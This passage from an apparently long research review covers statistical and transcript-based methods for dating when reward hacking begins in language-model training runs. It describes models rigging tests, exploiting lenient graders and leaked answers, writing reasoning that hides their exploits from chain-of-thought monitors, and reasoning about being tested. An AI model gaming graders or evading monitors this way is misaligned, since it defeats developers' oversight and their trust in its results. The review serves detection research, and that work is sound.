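These models assume that the exploit rate is flat, jumps, and is flat again. In real runs, the exploit rate often climbs over tens of steps, which these models fit badly. Maidstone, Fearnhead and Letchford (2017), in *Detecting changes in slope with an L₀ penalty*, illustrate this problem using data on a rotating bacterium. A model with constant pieces split each period of steady rotation into a series of short stationary periods that did not occur. They instead fitted connected straight lines, so that a change point is a point where the slope changes.

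For an exploit rate, the natural scale on which to look for a bend is the log-odds, ln(H/(1 − H)). A language model picks its outputs through a softmax, which turns unbounded scores into probabilities, and training shifts the scores. Deng and colleagues built their simulator on this basis. It applies each simulated update to the scores of the possible behaviours and then converts them back to probabilities. If every update raised the exploit's score by the same amount relative to the alternatives, the log-odds would follow a straight line while the exploit rate followed an S-shaped curve. The bend model is then

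log-odds of H(t) = a for t ≤ c, and a + b · (t − c) for t > c.

Suppose the exploit rate is 1% for 50 steps, and its log-odds then rise by 0.1 per step, so that the rate reaches 60% at step 100. A single-jump fit to the expected counts, without noise, puts the onset at step 77, when the rate is already 13% and has been growing for 26 steps. If the same run continues to step 150, the fit moves the onset to step 93, because the extra steps raise the average rate after the break and the best-fitting break moves later. Two studies of identical runs could therefore report onsets 16 steps apart because one of them trained for longer.

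The bend model gives the start of growth correctly in both cases. With 256 independent outputs per step and a run of 100 steps, the standard error of the bend is a little over one step. This precision depends on growth following a straight line, because the fit locates the bend largely by extending the later growth back to the baseline. If growth starts slowly and then speeds up, as one would expect from GRPO's self-reinforcing updates, the fit will put the bend too late. If only half of the prompts allow the exploit, its rate would level off at 50%, and the bend model would need a second bend to fit the plateau.

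Log-odds are hard to estimate when exploits are rare. At an exploit rate of 1%, a batch of 256 contains no exploits 7.6% of the time, which leaves the log-odds undefined. Estimates near this baseline also have about 25 times the variance of estimates at a rate of one half. The method of Maidstone and colleagues assumes equal noise at every point, although a later version, *cpop* (2022), lets the analyst weight the points. A simpler approach is to fit a logistic regression to the raw counts for each candidate bend and keep the bend with the highest likelihood.

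A Bayesian fit gives a probability for every possible position of the change. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) uses such models, with breaks in level or slope, to find the word at which a language model's answer becomes likely to turn out differently. For a gradual onset, a spread of probability over 20 steps would be more informative than a single date.

### Dating a run while it is going

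All of these fits need data from after the change. To stop a run in time, a developer needs a method that works step by step, and the classic one is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. It requires two rates fixed in advance, a normal rate p and an exploiting rate q. At each step it calculates how much better q explains the new batch than p does. For k exploits among n outputs, this evidence is

Z = k · ln(q/p) + (n − k) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

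The running score, in the form given by *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), is

S₀ = 0, Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Zₜ),

and the alarm comes at the first step where Sₜ reaches a limit h. Because the score cannot fall below zero, a long quiet period does not build up credit that would delay the alarm later.

In the invented run with the run_tests() loophole, most batches before step 64 contained no exploits and none contained more than two. With p = 0.2% and q = 2%, every batch with two exploits or fewer gives negative evidence, so the score is still zero at step 63. The next three batches have 3, 5 and 9 exploits, which bring the score to 2.3, 9.2 and 25.5. With h = 10, the alarm comes at step 66.

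*Autonomous Hamiltonian certification and changepoint detection* (2026), a paper on monitoring quantum devices, distinguishes the alarm step from the estimated onset. The estimated onset is the most likely start of the change. It is the step from which the accumulated evidence is greatest, which is the first step after the score was last zero. In the invented run, this is step 64. Lowering h to 5 would move the alarm earlier, to step 65, but would not change the estimated onset. A study that reports the alarm step as the onset adds a delay that depends on its choice of h.

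CUSUM is sensitive to the assumed rates. If the model's normal exploit rate were 1% instead of the assumed 0.2%, the score would rise by about 1.3 per step on average, and the alarm would sound after about eight steps without any change in behaviour. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) found that even small errors in the rates made CUSUM perform much worse. The paper's alternative method estimates the normal rate from the data as they arrive. It did about as well as a CUSUM given the correct rates when the change came late, but poorly when the change came early, before there was enough normal data to estimate the rate.

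### Where training data break the assumptions

The likelihoods above assume that outputs are independent draws at a rate that stays constant between breaks. Data from a training run violate these assumptions in at least three ways, each of which tends to produce false change points.

Successive steps are correlated because each update starts from the model that the last one left. A batch that happens to contain several exploits reinforces them, so the next batch is likely to contain more. *Generalised mixed effects models for changepoint analysis of biomedical time series data* (2024) reports that such autocorrelation generally inflates false positives in methods not designed for it. For example, if deviations at neighbouring steps have a correlation of 0.5, which fades geometrically with distance, the average over a long stretch has three times the variance that independence would imply,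 so chance alone can make two stretches look different. Smoothing makes this worse because neighbouring five-step averages share four of their five batches, which alone gives them a correlation of 0.8. An analyst should therefore fit change points to the raw counts and use the smoothed curve only for the plot.

Ordinary learning also changes the exploit rate. As a model gets better at programming, it writes fewer wrong programs, so more of its rigged tests accompany correct ones. The rate of full exploits can then drift down even if the model rigs tests just as often. *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise* (Romano and Fearnhead, 2020) shows that standard methods can report far too many changes when the average drifts. Its method, DeCAFS, models the drift as a random walk and the noise as autocorrelated, so that only an abrupt change counts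 as a break. Using it on exploit curves is risky because a slow onset is also a drift, and DeCAFS may attribute it to the random walk.

The third problem is that each step uses different prompts. In the earlier example, where all the exploits are on one prompt in 16, the number of exploits per batch has a variance of 8.3, compared with 2.5 for independent draws. This makes the improvements in fit about 3.3 times too large, which can be corrected by dividing them by that factor before comparing them with the penalty. Ordered prompts are harder to correct for. Deng and colleagues found that an easy-to-hard order makes hacking worse, but the exploit rate in such a run could also rise only because the later prompts are harder and the model had always cheated more on hard prompts. Repeatedly evaluating the model on a fixed set of prompts distinguishes the two explanations.

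### Why a jump in reward is not enough

It is tempting to date the onset from a sudden rise in the reward, which needs no labels, but honest learning produces the same shape. Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable GRPO*, trained three models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In all three, the training reward started slowly, rose rapidly and levelled off. They fitted it with the curve

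R(t) = R∞ − (R∞ − R₀)(1 + ωt)e^(−ωt),

where R₀ is the starting reward, R∞ the plateau and ω the speed. The curve is steepest at step 1/ω, when the reward has made 26% of its total gain. It explained at least 91% of the variance in the training reward of every model, including the one that Ghosh and colleagues consider the clearest case of healthy learning. A change-point method would find a break in that reward too. The reward for the empty templates in *Debate as Reward* had the same shape.

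Ghosh and colleagues therefore estimate how fast the training reward and the reward on held-out problems approach their plateaus, and divide the held-out speed by the training speed. They read a ratio near 1 as healthy and near 0 as hacking. Two of their models showed low ratios when trained with groups of four outputs. But nobody labelled exploits, and a model that merely overfits its training problems would also have a low ratio. If one grader scores both sets, an exploit that works on every problem would raise both rewards and leave the ratio near 1. The estimate is also too coarse to date an onset, since it uses a rolling window that covers 45% of the evaluation span.

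The main problem is telling exploitation apart from honest improvement, and a clean reward on the same scale as the proxy solves it. Honest improvement raises both scores and cancels when one is subtracted from the other, so a change in the difference suggests that the policy is exploiting a flaw in the grader.

### CHERRL's joint rule

The planted bonuses of Wang and colleagues make this subtraction possible. In their environment, CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL), J_unbiased is the first judge's score, and b is 1 if the second judge finds the planted feature and 0 otherwise. The model trains on the sum

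J_biased = J_unbiased + α · b,

with α = 0.5 in the main experiments. They trained Qwen3-4B in this way on two datasets, VerInstruct for instruction following and HealthBench for medical questions, with one of four planted features in each run.

The onset rule uses two curves. The reward gap G(t) is the average of J_biased − J_unbiased over all outputs at step t. The shortcut prevalence M(t) is the percentage of outputs with a proxy score of at least 0.99 that match a text pattern for the planted feature. After smoothing both, Wang and colleagues place the onset at the first step where

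G(t) ≥ Δ and M(t) ≥ m,

for a chosen gap Δ and a chosen percentage m.

The first condition measures the gap G(t) between two rewards that differ only by the bonus, so G(t) is exactly α times the share of outputs in which the second judge found the feature. With α = 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means that the judge found the feature in 20% of outputs. The joint rule therefore uses the divergence between a proxy and a clean reward as its signal, but it dates onset to the step at which two measures of prevalence have both passed chosen levels, without fitting a change in either curve.

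The two conditions check each other. G(t) relies on a language model's judgement over all outputs, while M(t) relies on text patterns among the high scorers. M(t) is also biased upwards. If clean scores run from 0 to 1, an output with the bonus needs a clean score of only 0.49 to count as a high scorer, while one without it needs 0.99. Suppose 10% of outputs have the feature and that, both with and without it, half of outputs have clean scores of at least 0.49 and a tenth have at least 0.99. The feature then appears in 36% of the high scorers, more than three times its true share. The gap is only 0.05, which is below all the levels Wang and colleagues used, so the joint rule does not report an onset.

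Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as a rise in the bias term while the true reward stays level or falls, but both conditions in their onset rule test only the rise. In the downstream results on the HealthBench benchmark, the untrained model scored 42.8 and a model trained without any bonus scored 47.4. The models that learned to exploit the word and tone bonuses scored 44.4 and 43.2, slightly better than the untrained model but worse than the one trained without a bonus. Only the self-praise model, at 36.1, fell below its starting point. A rule that waited for quality to drop below the untrained model's level would probably have missed the other two. Measuring the damage in those two runs requires comparing them with a control run without the flaw.

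### Abrupt and gradual onsets

Change-point dating works best if exploitation starts abruptly, and the best-known evidence for abrupt shifts predates the current wave of language-model training. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, an epidemic, blood-sugar control and an Atari game. With five of the rewards, more capable agents had worse true performance, and in four of these cases the decline was sudden. In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway, and the reward was average speed instead of average journey time. Smaller agents merged the cars with a slight slowdown, while larger ones kept the main road fast by stopping the cars permanently on the slip road, which stranded their passengers.

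The shifts that Pan and colleagues called phase transitions appeared as model size increased. Each size was a separate agent that had finished training, so the shifts do not show how quickly any one agent changed its behaviour. Pan and colleagues give a single curve over training time, from the Atari game. The proxy reward and the true reward rose together at first, and further training then reduced the true reward.

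Language model runs vary in how much their onset depends on the threshold. When Wang and colleagues changed their thresholds, the onset moved by no more than 14 steps in four of the six runs that hacked, but by 142 steps in the run with the format bonus. In that run the feature took about 140 steps to spread from 20% to 30%, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0.

In the extreme case, the curve has no break. Suppose the gap between the proxy and the clean reward grows with the square of the step number from the start of the run. The curve bends equally everywhere, but a least-squares fit with one bend still returns a date, exactly in the middle of the run. The estimated onset would be step 100 in a run of 200 steps, and step 200 if the same run continued to step 400. An analyst can catch this by refitting with the last part of the run removed. If the date moves, it depends partly on the length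 of the run, and it is better to report how fast the gap grows than a single onset step.

### Use on exploit curves so far

Published work that dates exploitation by fitting change points to an exploit curve is very hard to find. Recent studies with suitable data, such as those by Deng and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues, use thresholds instead. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* also uses a threshold, a sustained exploit rate of 25%.

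The nearest work on reward hacking is *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025). One of its detectors takes ten inputs, including the largest jump in reward and the number of jumps over three standard deviations. It marks whole episodes as anomalous, so it does not date the start of exploitation. Other work in reinforcement learning mostly uses change-point methods to detect changes in the environment. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that noise in the reward can delay this detection, which is likely to be true of detecting exploits as well.

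*How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) applied CUSUM and ruptures, a standard change-point library, to the difference in a language model's surprisal between ungrammatical and grammatical sentences across training checkpoints. The breaks marked when the model began to distinguish the two. Researchers could apply the same software to exploit counts. Deng and colleagues plan to release the step-by-step labels of their 325 runs, which would let researchers test whether fitted change points are more consistent across repeated runs than the step at which hacking reaches half of the outputs.

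## Onset as judged from the model's transcripts

Thresholds and change points both rely on a count of exploits, and to write the program that counts them, someone must already know what the exploit looks like. A person can start reading the transcripts without that knowledge. *Debate as Reward* reports that its developers found their model's empty templates this way.

### What reading adds to counting

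Reading transcripts can reveal exploits that nobody has listed. *BenchShield* analysed agent transcripts and found a recurring exploit that was missing from its own classification. The grader opened the agent's submitted file with a Python function that can execute code stored in the file, which let the agent run its own code during grading.

Software can do part of this search. *Hodoscope* (2026) presents a tool that groups similar actions by AI agents and highlights the groups that are much more common in one set of transcripts than in another. One test compared about 7,000 actions by GPT-5 on ordinary programming tasks with about 26,000 on tasks that can be passed only by cheating. The tool found separate groups for editing the tests, adding special cases and storing internal state to game the evaluation. The creators of those tasks had to read whole transcripts to find such patterns.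 The same comparison between an early and a late checkpoint could produce a list of candidate exploits, whose onset could then be dated.

Reading transcripts also reveals failed attempts, such as the one at step 9 of the invented run, which did not affect the reward curve. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark on which agents repair faulty computer systems, separates attempts from successes using a language-model judge that rates suspicion from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.3 counts as an attempt, and at least 0.85 as an exploit. The exploit is successful if the agent also got the reward. Applied to a training run, these categories would give three onsets, the first attempt, the first exploit and the first successful exploit, but these would again depend on thresholds, here for the judge's suspicion score.

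Unlike an exploit rate, a transcript can also show what led to an exploit. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) dates the onset within a task to the first recorded step that shows a tendency to exploit the evaluation. In 57 transcripts of spontaneous hacks, the annotations attribute 27 onsets to something the agent had observed, such as exposed answer labels or a lenient scoring rule, and 24 to the agent's recorded reasoning.

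### How far readers agree

Two readers may disagree about the same transcript. Wang and colleagues measured this for the features they had planted in CHERRL. Five people each labelled the same 120 outputs from four runs, with ten outputs per run from before the reference onset, ten from around it and ten from after. A label of 0 meant that the planted feature was absent, 1 that it was weak or occasional, and 2 that it was a stable part of the answer. The readers first practised on separate examples, then labelled the outputs in random order without seeing the training step, the reward or one another's labels.

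On average, two readers gave the same label 85.1% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, which Cohen's kappa corrects for:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance).

Quadratic-weighted kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It squares the distance between labels, so a disagreement between 0 and 2 counts four times as much as one between 0 and 1. Its average over the pairs of readers was 0.874. Krippendorff's alpha, which applies the same idea to all five readers at once, was 0.897. All five readers agreed on 85 of the 120 outputs. Of the other 35, they split between absent (0) and weak (1) on 16 and between weak and stable (2) on 18, and only one output received both a 0 and a 2.

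These figures are high, but the five readers had co-written the paper and knew which feature to look for. The audit shows that informed readers can recognise a known exploit consistently, but it does not test whether they would have noticed an unknown one. Also, two thirds of the outputs came from before or after the transition, where the right label is probably easier to see.

The readers labelled single outputs and did not date any runs. Turning their labels into an onset requires a further rule, such as taking the first step at which most readers see the feature in a tenth of the outputs. The 16 cases where readers split between "absent" and "weak" matter most for such a rule, because they concern the feature's first signs.

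The date also depends on how many outputs a person can read. At an exploit rate of 2%, someone who samples 20 outputs from a step has a 33% chance of seeing an exploit, and would need to sample 149 for a 95% chance. At a rate of 10%, 20 outputs give an 88% chance. Someone who reads only a few outputs per step will therefore tend to notice exploitation only once it is fairly common.

### Searching a run for its onset

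Nobody can read every step closely, so Wang and colleagues tested how well language models choose where to look. Their Reward Hacking Detection Agent has access to the training log and the grading criteria, but not to the clean reward, the bonus or the reference onset from the joint rule. It can read chosen steps, check for familiar kinds of shortcut, run Python code and keep a list of hypotheses.

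The method was compared with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and with a fixed chain-of-thought monitor. The monitor is a language model that reads three outputs, with their reasoning, from each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judges each step separately. A fixed rule then picks the earliest suspicious step that later steps support. The table gives the onsets found by the best version of each method.

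| Run | Reference onset | Detection agent | Claude Code | Fixed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 482 | 490 | 332 |
| VerInstruct, favoured words | 116 | 132 | 220 | 169 |
| HealthBench, favoured words | 91 | 86 | 96 | none |
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 75 | 91 | none |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 383 | 341 | 283 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 454 | 474 | none |
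| Total distance from reference | – | 120 | 198 | 217 (three runs) |

The detection agent's errors total 120 steps, but 82 of those come from the format run, where the feature spread slowly. In the other five runs, the agent was off by 4 to 16 steps. The agent and this version of Claude Code both used the model Qwen3.5-plus, so the agent's tools and search procedure probably account for much of its lead.

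A second version of the agent, using a different model, dated the onset in the HealthBench self-praise run to within one step of the reference but misidentified the exploit as a formatting template. A developer who trusted that report would fix the wrong flaw. All six test runs contained hacking, so the test does not measure how often the agent would report an onset in a run without one.

The fixed monitor raised no alarm in three of the six runs. When also given the scores, it still missed three, and its total error on the others rose to 300 steps. Its dates also varied widely between repeats. Over four of the runs, the average variance was 26,962 (a standard deviation of about 164 steps), compared with 62 (about 8 steps) for the agent. Consistent dates can still be wrong, however. Claude Code with Anthropic's Opus model varied slightly less than the agent but placed the format onset 180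 steps too early.

The monitor's design makes some of this unsurprising. If 20% of outputs contain the feature, three outputs will all lack it about half the time. The VerInstruct run with favoured words lasted 631 steps, so the monitor's samples were about 42 steps apart. Also, a friendly closing phrase looks suspicious only when a reader compares early answers with late ones.

The agent's successful searches began by comparing transcripts from different points in the run. In one trace from the HealthBench run with favoured words, it sampled early, middle and late steps and noticed that answers had begun to close with phrases such as "feel free". It measured how common the phrase was at several steps and found a bracket where it went from rare to common. It then read the steps inside the bracket closely and dated the onset to step 91, the same as the reference. Wang and colleagues call this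 strategy "bracket-and-shrink".

Each check can halve the bracket, so ten checks are enough to find one step among 631 if the exploit becomes steadily more common. But if the model hacks, collapses and hacks again, the exploit rate rises twice and halving may lead to either rise, so the first sweep has to be broad enough to reveal both.

In one trace, an earlier version of the agent dated the onset without the intermediate checks. It mainly compared the first checkpoint with the last, found the last one full of the favoured words, and chose step 631, while the reference onset was step 116. The agent was right that the model had hacked, but it reported a step at which the exploit was already obvious instead of the step at which it emerged. The final version made similar errors in some runs when Wang and colleagues allowed it only a few tool calls. More calls usually helped, though in the format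 run they often led the agent to choose a later step with stronger evidence over the first threshold crossing.

### Reasoning about the grader before exploits spread

Signs of exploitation may appear before the exploit rate rises. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang looked for three abilities that a model might acquire first: judging whether a program is correct, predicting whether the grader will accept it, and explaining how a wrong program could pass. They call the combination PRIME.

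The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on competition programming problems. The grader was an incomplete set of tests with three loopholes, one of which let a program pass by returning an object that compares as equal to any expected answer. A complete set of tests provided the clean reward, and an output counted as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the incomplete tests and less than 0.1 on the complete ones.

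Two language models read the chain of thought in the training outputs and scored it from 0 to 5 for each of the three abilities. The researchers also asked each checkpoint direct questions about a fixed set of programs, and the same two judges scored the answers for the same abilities. With scores reduced to high or low, the judges agreed with each other on 94% of labels and with human annotators on 92%.

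When measured with direct questions, the model's ability to judge correctness passed an onset threshold of 0.25 at about step 27. Its ability to predict the grader passed the threshold at step 47, and its ability to explain exploits passed it at step 103. The exploit rate did not reach a sustained 25% until step 164, about 60 steps later.

That lead depends on the definition of onset. A score of 0.25 for an ability is not equivalent to an exploit rate of 25%, and a 2% threshold would have given an earlier hacking onset and a shorter lead. In one of the paper's examples, the model uses the equality exploit at step 40, well before its ability to explain exploits passed the threshold. In the paper, PRIME came before frequent hacking, but it may not have come before the first hack.

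The lead also comes from questioning the model, which requires saved checkpoints as well as transcripts. Of the recognition of exploit mechanisms that direct questions revealed, about 33% did not appear in the chain of thought.

Beigi and colleagues also tested whether PRIME improves forecasts based on the current exploit rate. They scored 200 checkpoints from before the hacking onset by the share of known hacks for which each showed all three abilities, then sorted them by this PRIME score and by exploit rate. Among checkpoints with an exploit rate below 5%, the rate twenty steps later was 5% for those with a low score and 37% for those with a high score. Checkpoints that were already hacking 15% to 30% of the time but had a low score reached only 25%.

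This is good evidence that the score provides information that the exploit rate doesn't. Some of that information could be how far training has progressed, since the score rises over time and the comparison holds only the exploit rate constant. The relationship also varied between models. In a comparison of several models, Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest PRIME score (0.82) but hacked less than the other instruction-tuned models.

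Transcripts can also help identify when the model's stated view of its exploits changes, which a count of exploits would not show. The researchers examined the model's reasoning about a fixed set of hacks. The model presented them as correct solutions 82% of the time at step 40 and 14% at step 200, while the rate at which it acknowledged that the output was wrong rose from 11% to 74%.

Reasoning about the grader can also spread without exploitation. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) examined part of the reinforcement learning of the reasoning model o3. On alignment tests, the share of outputs that mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. Broader reasoning about grading and oversight also increased, on both these tests and engineering tasks. Successful reward hacking in the training environments stayed very low throughout. Using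 the first rise in such reasoning as the onset would therefore have assigned a start date to exploitation that had barely occurred.

The same work illustrates why a keyword search is a poor substitute for reading the transcripts. Words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" increasingly referred to oversight, and their meanings shifted during training. The researchers needed extensive manual review to spot these uses.

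### Exploits that the reasoning does not mention

Reading the chain of thought misses exploitation that the model doesn't write about. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three models on three tasks with flawed rewards. In one task, the prompt set a word limit but the grader rewarded only answers that exceeded it. By the end of training, every model broke the limit essentially every time, which a word count would have caught, but its reasoning mostly discussed how to stay within the limit. Across the three tasks, a monitor that read the prompt and the reasoning, but not the answer, flagged only 18% of the exploits on average.

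In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) developed a test for exploits like these. In one of their environments, the correct answer to a mathematics problem appears before the question, disguised as a problem number. In another, the grader accepts any negative number as correct. One model trained there reached 22 in its reasoning and then submitted −22.

Their method, TRACE, assumes that exploiting the grader takes less work than doing the task. Software cuts off the chain of thought at several points, forces the model to answer at once, and records the average reward. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of that reward against the share of the reasoning kept:

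TRACE = ∫₀¹ E[reward | first share x of the reasoning] dx.

Suppose an honest model earns an average of 0.1 when its reasoning is cut off before the 80% mark, and 1 when it is cut off at or after that mark. Its score is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.28. A model that copies the leaked answer might earn 0.9 at every cut-off and score 0.9, however long and plausible its reasoning is. TRACE flags a response if its score exceeds the model's average score before training.

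The team compared TRACE with monitors that read the full chain of thought, using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed exploits and false alarms. In a mathematics test with leaked answers, TRACE came close to 1.0 and the monitor levelled off near 0.7. In the programming version, TRACE reached 0.6 and the monitor stayed below 0.1. The monitors did better when the leaked answer required some calculation, such as "3x3+3" instead of 12, because the model then had to write the calculation down.

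TRACE could also help date an onset, because its average score rose sharply when a model started to hack and stayed flat in a model trained without the loophole. Researchers can plot this score over training even when they don't know the exploit. Wang, Joshi and colleagues used TRACE to look for the loophole, but not to estimate onset steps. They sorted responses into high and low scorers and asked a language model how the groups differed. The language model identified the disguised answers, but they had already told it in the prompt that hacking cases typically have hints at the start of the question, so this is weak evidence that the method can uncover an unknown loophole.

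The method needs saved checkpoints and many extra samples. It doesn't work if a model skips its reasoning, as one small model did, because there is nothing to truncate. Needlessly long reasoning on easy problems raises the score even without an exploit. If the untrained model already exploits the grader, the threshold will be too high.

The model's actions also provide evidence, but they are weaker evidence on their own. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) tested a GPT-5.4 monitor on transcripts of agents hacking computer tasks. With the threshold set to flag 5% of honest transcripts, the monitor caught 82% of the hacks with access to the full reasoning and 44% with only the actions and their results.

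### Correcting for labelling errors

If a judge reads a sample from every step, its labels give an exploit rate, and the rules for thresholds and change points apply again. That rate contains the judge's mistakes. Let sensitivity be the share of exploits that the judge flags, and let the false-positive rate be the share of other outputs that it flags. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, in slightly different notation,

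observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 1%, an observed rate of 2% means a true rate of (0.02 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01), or about 1.1%. If the false-positive rate is 2%, the observed rate would be 2% even with no exploits. The table applies the formula to low and high thresholds. Its third and fourth rows use the figures from *Terminal Wrench*, and the last row combines Yan and Hewitt's 18% with an assumed false-positive rate of 1%.

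| Sensitivity | False-positive rate | True rate at an observed 2% | True rate at an observed 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1% | 1.1% | 55% |
| 0.90 | 2% | 0% | 55% |
| 0.82 | 5% | no valid value | 58% |
| 0.44 | 5% | no valid value | never reaches 50% |
| 0.18 | 1% | 5.9% | never reaches 50% |

False positives distort the onset date most when the threshold is low, and missed exploits when it is high. If a judge catches 18% of exploits, a model that always exploits the grader would have a measured rate of only 18%, so no onset would be recorded at a 50% threshold. If the judge's false-positive rate is 5%, an observed rate of 2% is lower than its mistakes alone should produce, and the formula gives a negative rate. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) describes this limitation for medical tests.

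These errors shift the estimated onset. Suppose the log-odds of the true exploit rate rise by 0.1 per step. With a 2% threshold, the estimate would be about 6 steps too early using the judge in the first row and about 11 steps too late using the judge in the last row. Two studies of the same run could date its onset about 17 steps apart while using the same threshold.

Subtracting the rate observed at step 0 cancels the false positives and leaves the true rise multiplied by (sensitivity − false-positive rate). For the first judge, an observed rise of 5 percentage points means a true rise of 5.6 points. If the untrained model never exploits the grader, every flag on its outputs is a mistake, so those outputs also provide an easy estimate of the false-positive rate.

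Sensitivity is harder to estimate, because someone has to find and label real exploits, including those the judge missed. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the same correction to a judge of scientific reviews, used 70 positive and 94 negative examples. The judge flagged 3 of the 94 negatives, a false-positive rate of 3.2% with a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. That error is much too large for correcting an exploit rate near 2%. Estimating a 1% false-positive rate with a standard error of 0.25 points takes about 1,600 honest outputs. The paper includes this uncertainty in its results by resampling the data and the two error rates 10,000 times.

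A weak judge makes the correction unstable, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns, because the denominator is small. For the last judge in the table, the denominator is 0.17, so the correction multiplies sampling noise by about six.

The hand-labelled examples also have to resemble the outputs that the judge reads. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends using the same sampling method for both. Error rates measured on high-scoring outputs, for example, may not hold for the whole batch. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of a judge that missed most faults in customer-service-style transactions, adds that both must use the same unit, because sensitivity to a recurring pattern is not the same as sensitivity to a single turn.

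That study's judge flagged nothing in one test set, but a count of zero is weak evidence about the true rate when the judge's sensitivity is low. If a judge is known to catch 20% of exploits and flags none of 256 outputs, the true rate could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence. If the judge cannot recognise a particular exploit, its sensitivity to that exploit is zero, and a count of zero puts no upper limit on the exploit's true rate.

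Training can also change the judge's error rates. Suppose the true exploit rate rises from 10% to 50% while the model's reasoning becomes less revealing, so that the judge's sensitivity falls from 0.9 to 0.18. Ignoring false positives, the observed rate is 9% at both points. A change-point method would detect no change, and correcting the observed rate with the original sensitivity would not help. The remedy is to hand-label outputs from early, middle and late checkpoints and estimate the error rates separately for each.

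### Reading with hindsight

Most of these readers knew more than anyone could have known at the onset. The 57 transcripts in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* all came from tasks on which the agent had hacked. A reader who knows this may mistake an innocent look at the scoring code for the first sign of a plan. Wang and colleagues' search agent read finished runs, so it could use the late outputs to decide what to look for in the early ones.

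Knowing the late outputs helps in dating the onset, because they show which early oddities mattered, but it can also make the date too early. In the VerInstruct run with favoured words, some of those words appeared in ordinary answers before the model used them as a strategy. A reader who has already seen the last checkpoint may count those appearances as the start.

Claims of early warning are more open to doubt. Beigi and colleagues also measured PRIME from the model's internal activations, and these measurements passed their thresholds at about steps 22, 43 and 96, slightly earlier than those from direct questions. But they built the activation measure from labelled examples at step 200, when hacking was already common, and then applied it to earlier checkpoints. The signal was present at step 96, but nobody could have used that measure to raise an alarm then. The direct questions do not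 depend on a late checkpoint, but the forecasting score needs a set of known hacks to ask about.

Researchers can reduce bias in an onset date by mixing outputs from hacked runs with outputs from control runs and hiding both the step and the outcome from the reader, which extends what the CHERRL audit did. Testing an early warning requires a stricter procedure, in which the reader sees the log only up to step t and decides whether to raise an alarm before seeing the next step. The warning date is the step at which the reader raises the alarm, even if the reader later places the onset earlier.

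## How far the reported step moves when the definition changes

Two methods, or two versions of one method, can give different onsets for the same run. The invented run below shows how large the differences can be. Researchers evaluate the model on 200 outputs every 10 steps and count the exploits.

| Step | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 | 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
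| Exploits | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 14 | 33 | 70 | 120 | 160 |
| Exploit rate | 0.5% | 0% | 1% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1% | 3% | 7% | 16.5% | 35% | 60% | 80% |

Eight rules applied to these counts give the following onsets.

| Onset rule | Onset |
|---|---|
| First exploit in any evaluation | 0 |
| Fitted bend in the log-odds | about 46 |
| Over 2%, averaged over five neighbouring evaluations | 50 |
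| Over 2% | 60 |
| Rise of 0.05 from step 0, held for two evaluations | 70 |
| Best single-break binomial fit | 90 |
| At least 25%, held for two evaluations | 90 |
| At least 50% | 100 |

A rate over 2% requires at least five exploits in 200 outputs, and step 60 is the first with that many. The rate starts at 0.5%, so a rise of 0.05 requires a rate of 5.5%, or 11 exploits. Step 70 has 14 exploits and step 80 has 33, so the rise holds for two evaluations. The rate is only 35% at step 90, so the 50% rule gives step 100.

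In the single-break model, a break at step 90 improves the fit by 846, compared with 803 at step 80 and 740 at step 100. The bend fit gives a much earlier date because it extends the later growth back to the point where it meets the 0.7% baseline. That date has a standard error of about five steps, mostly because the baseline is estimated from only seven exploits.

Wong and colleagues count a model as hacking when exploits outnumber correct answers, so their rule also needs the number of correct answers. If at least 33 outputs were correct at step 80 and fewer than 70 were correct at step 90, the onset would be step 90. If at least 33 were correct at step 80 and at least 70 at step 90, the onset would be step 100, where 120 outputs were exploits and at most 80 could be correct.

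The early dates are less repeatable than the late ones. If the true exploit rates were those in the table and the researchers repeated every evaluation with new outputs, the "over 2%" rule would give step 60 in about 52% of repeats, an earlier step in 27% and a later one in 20%. The 50% rule would give step 100 in more than 99% of repeats.

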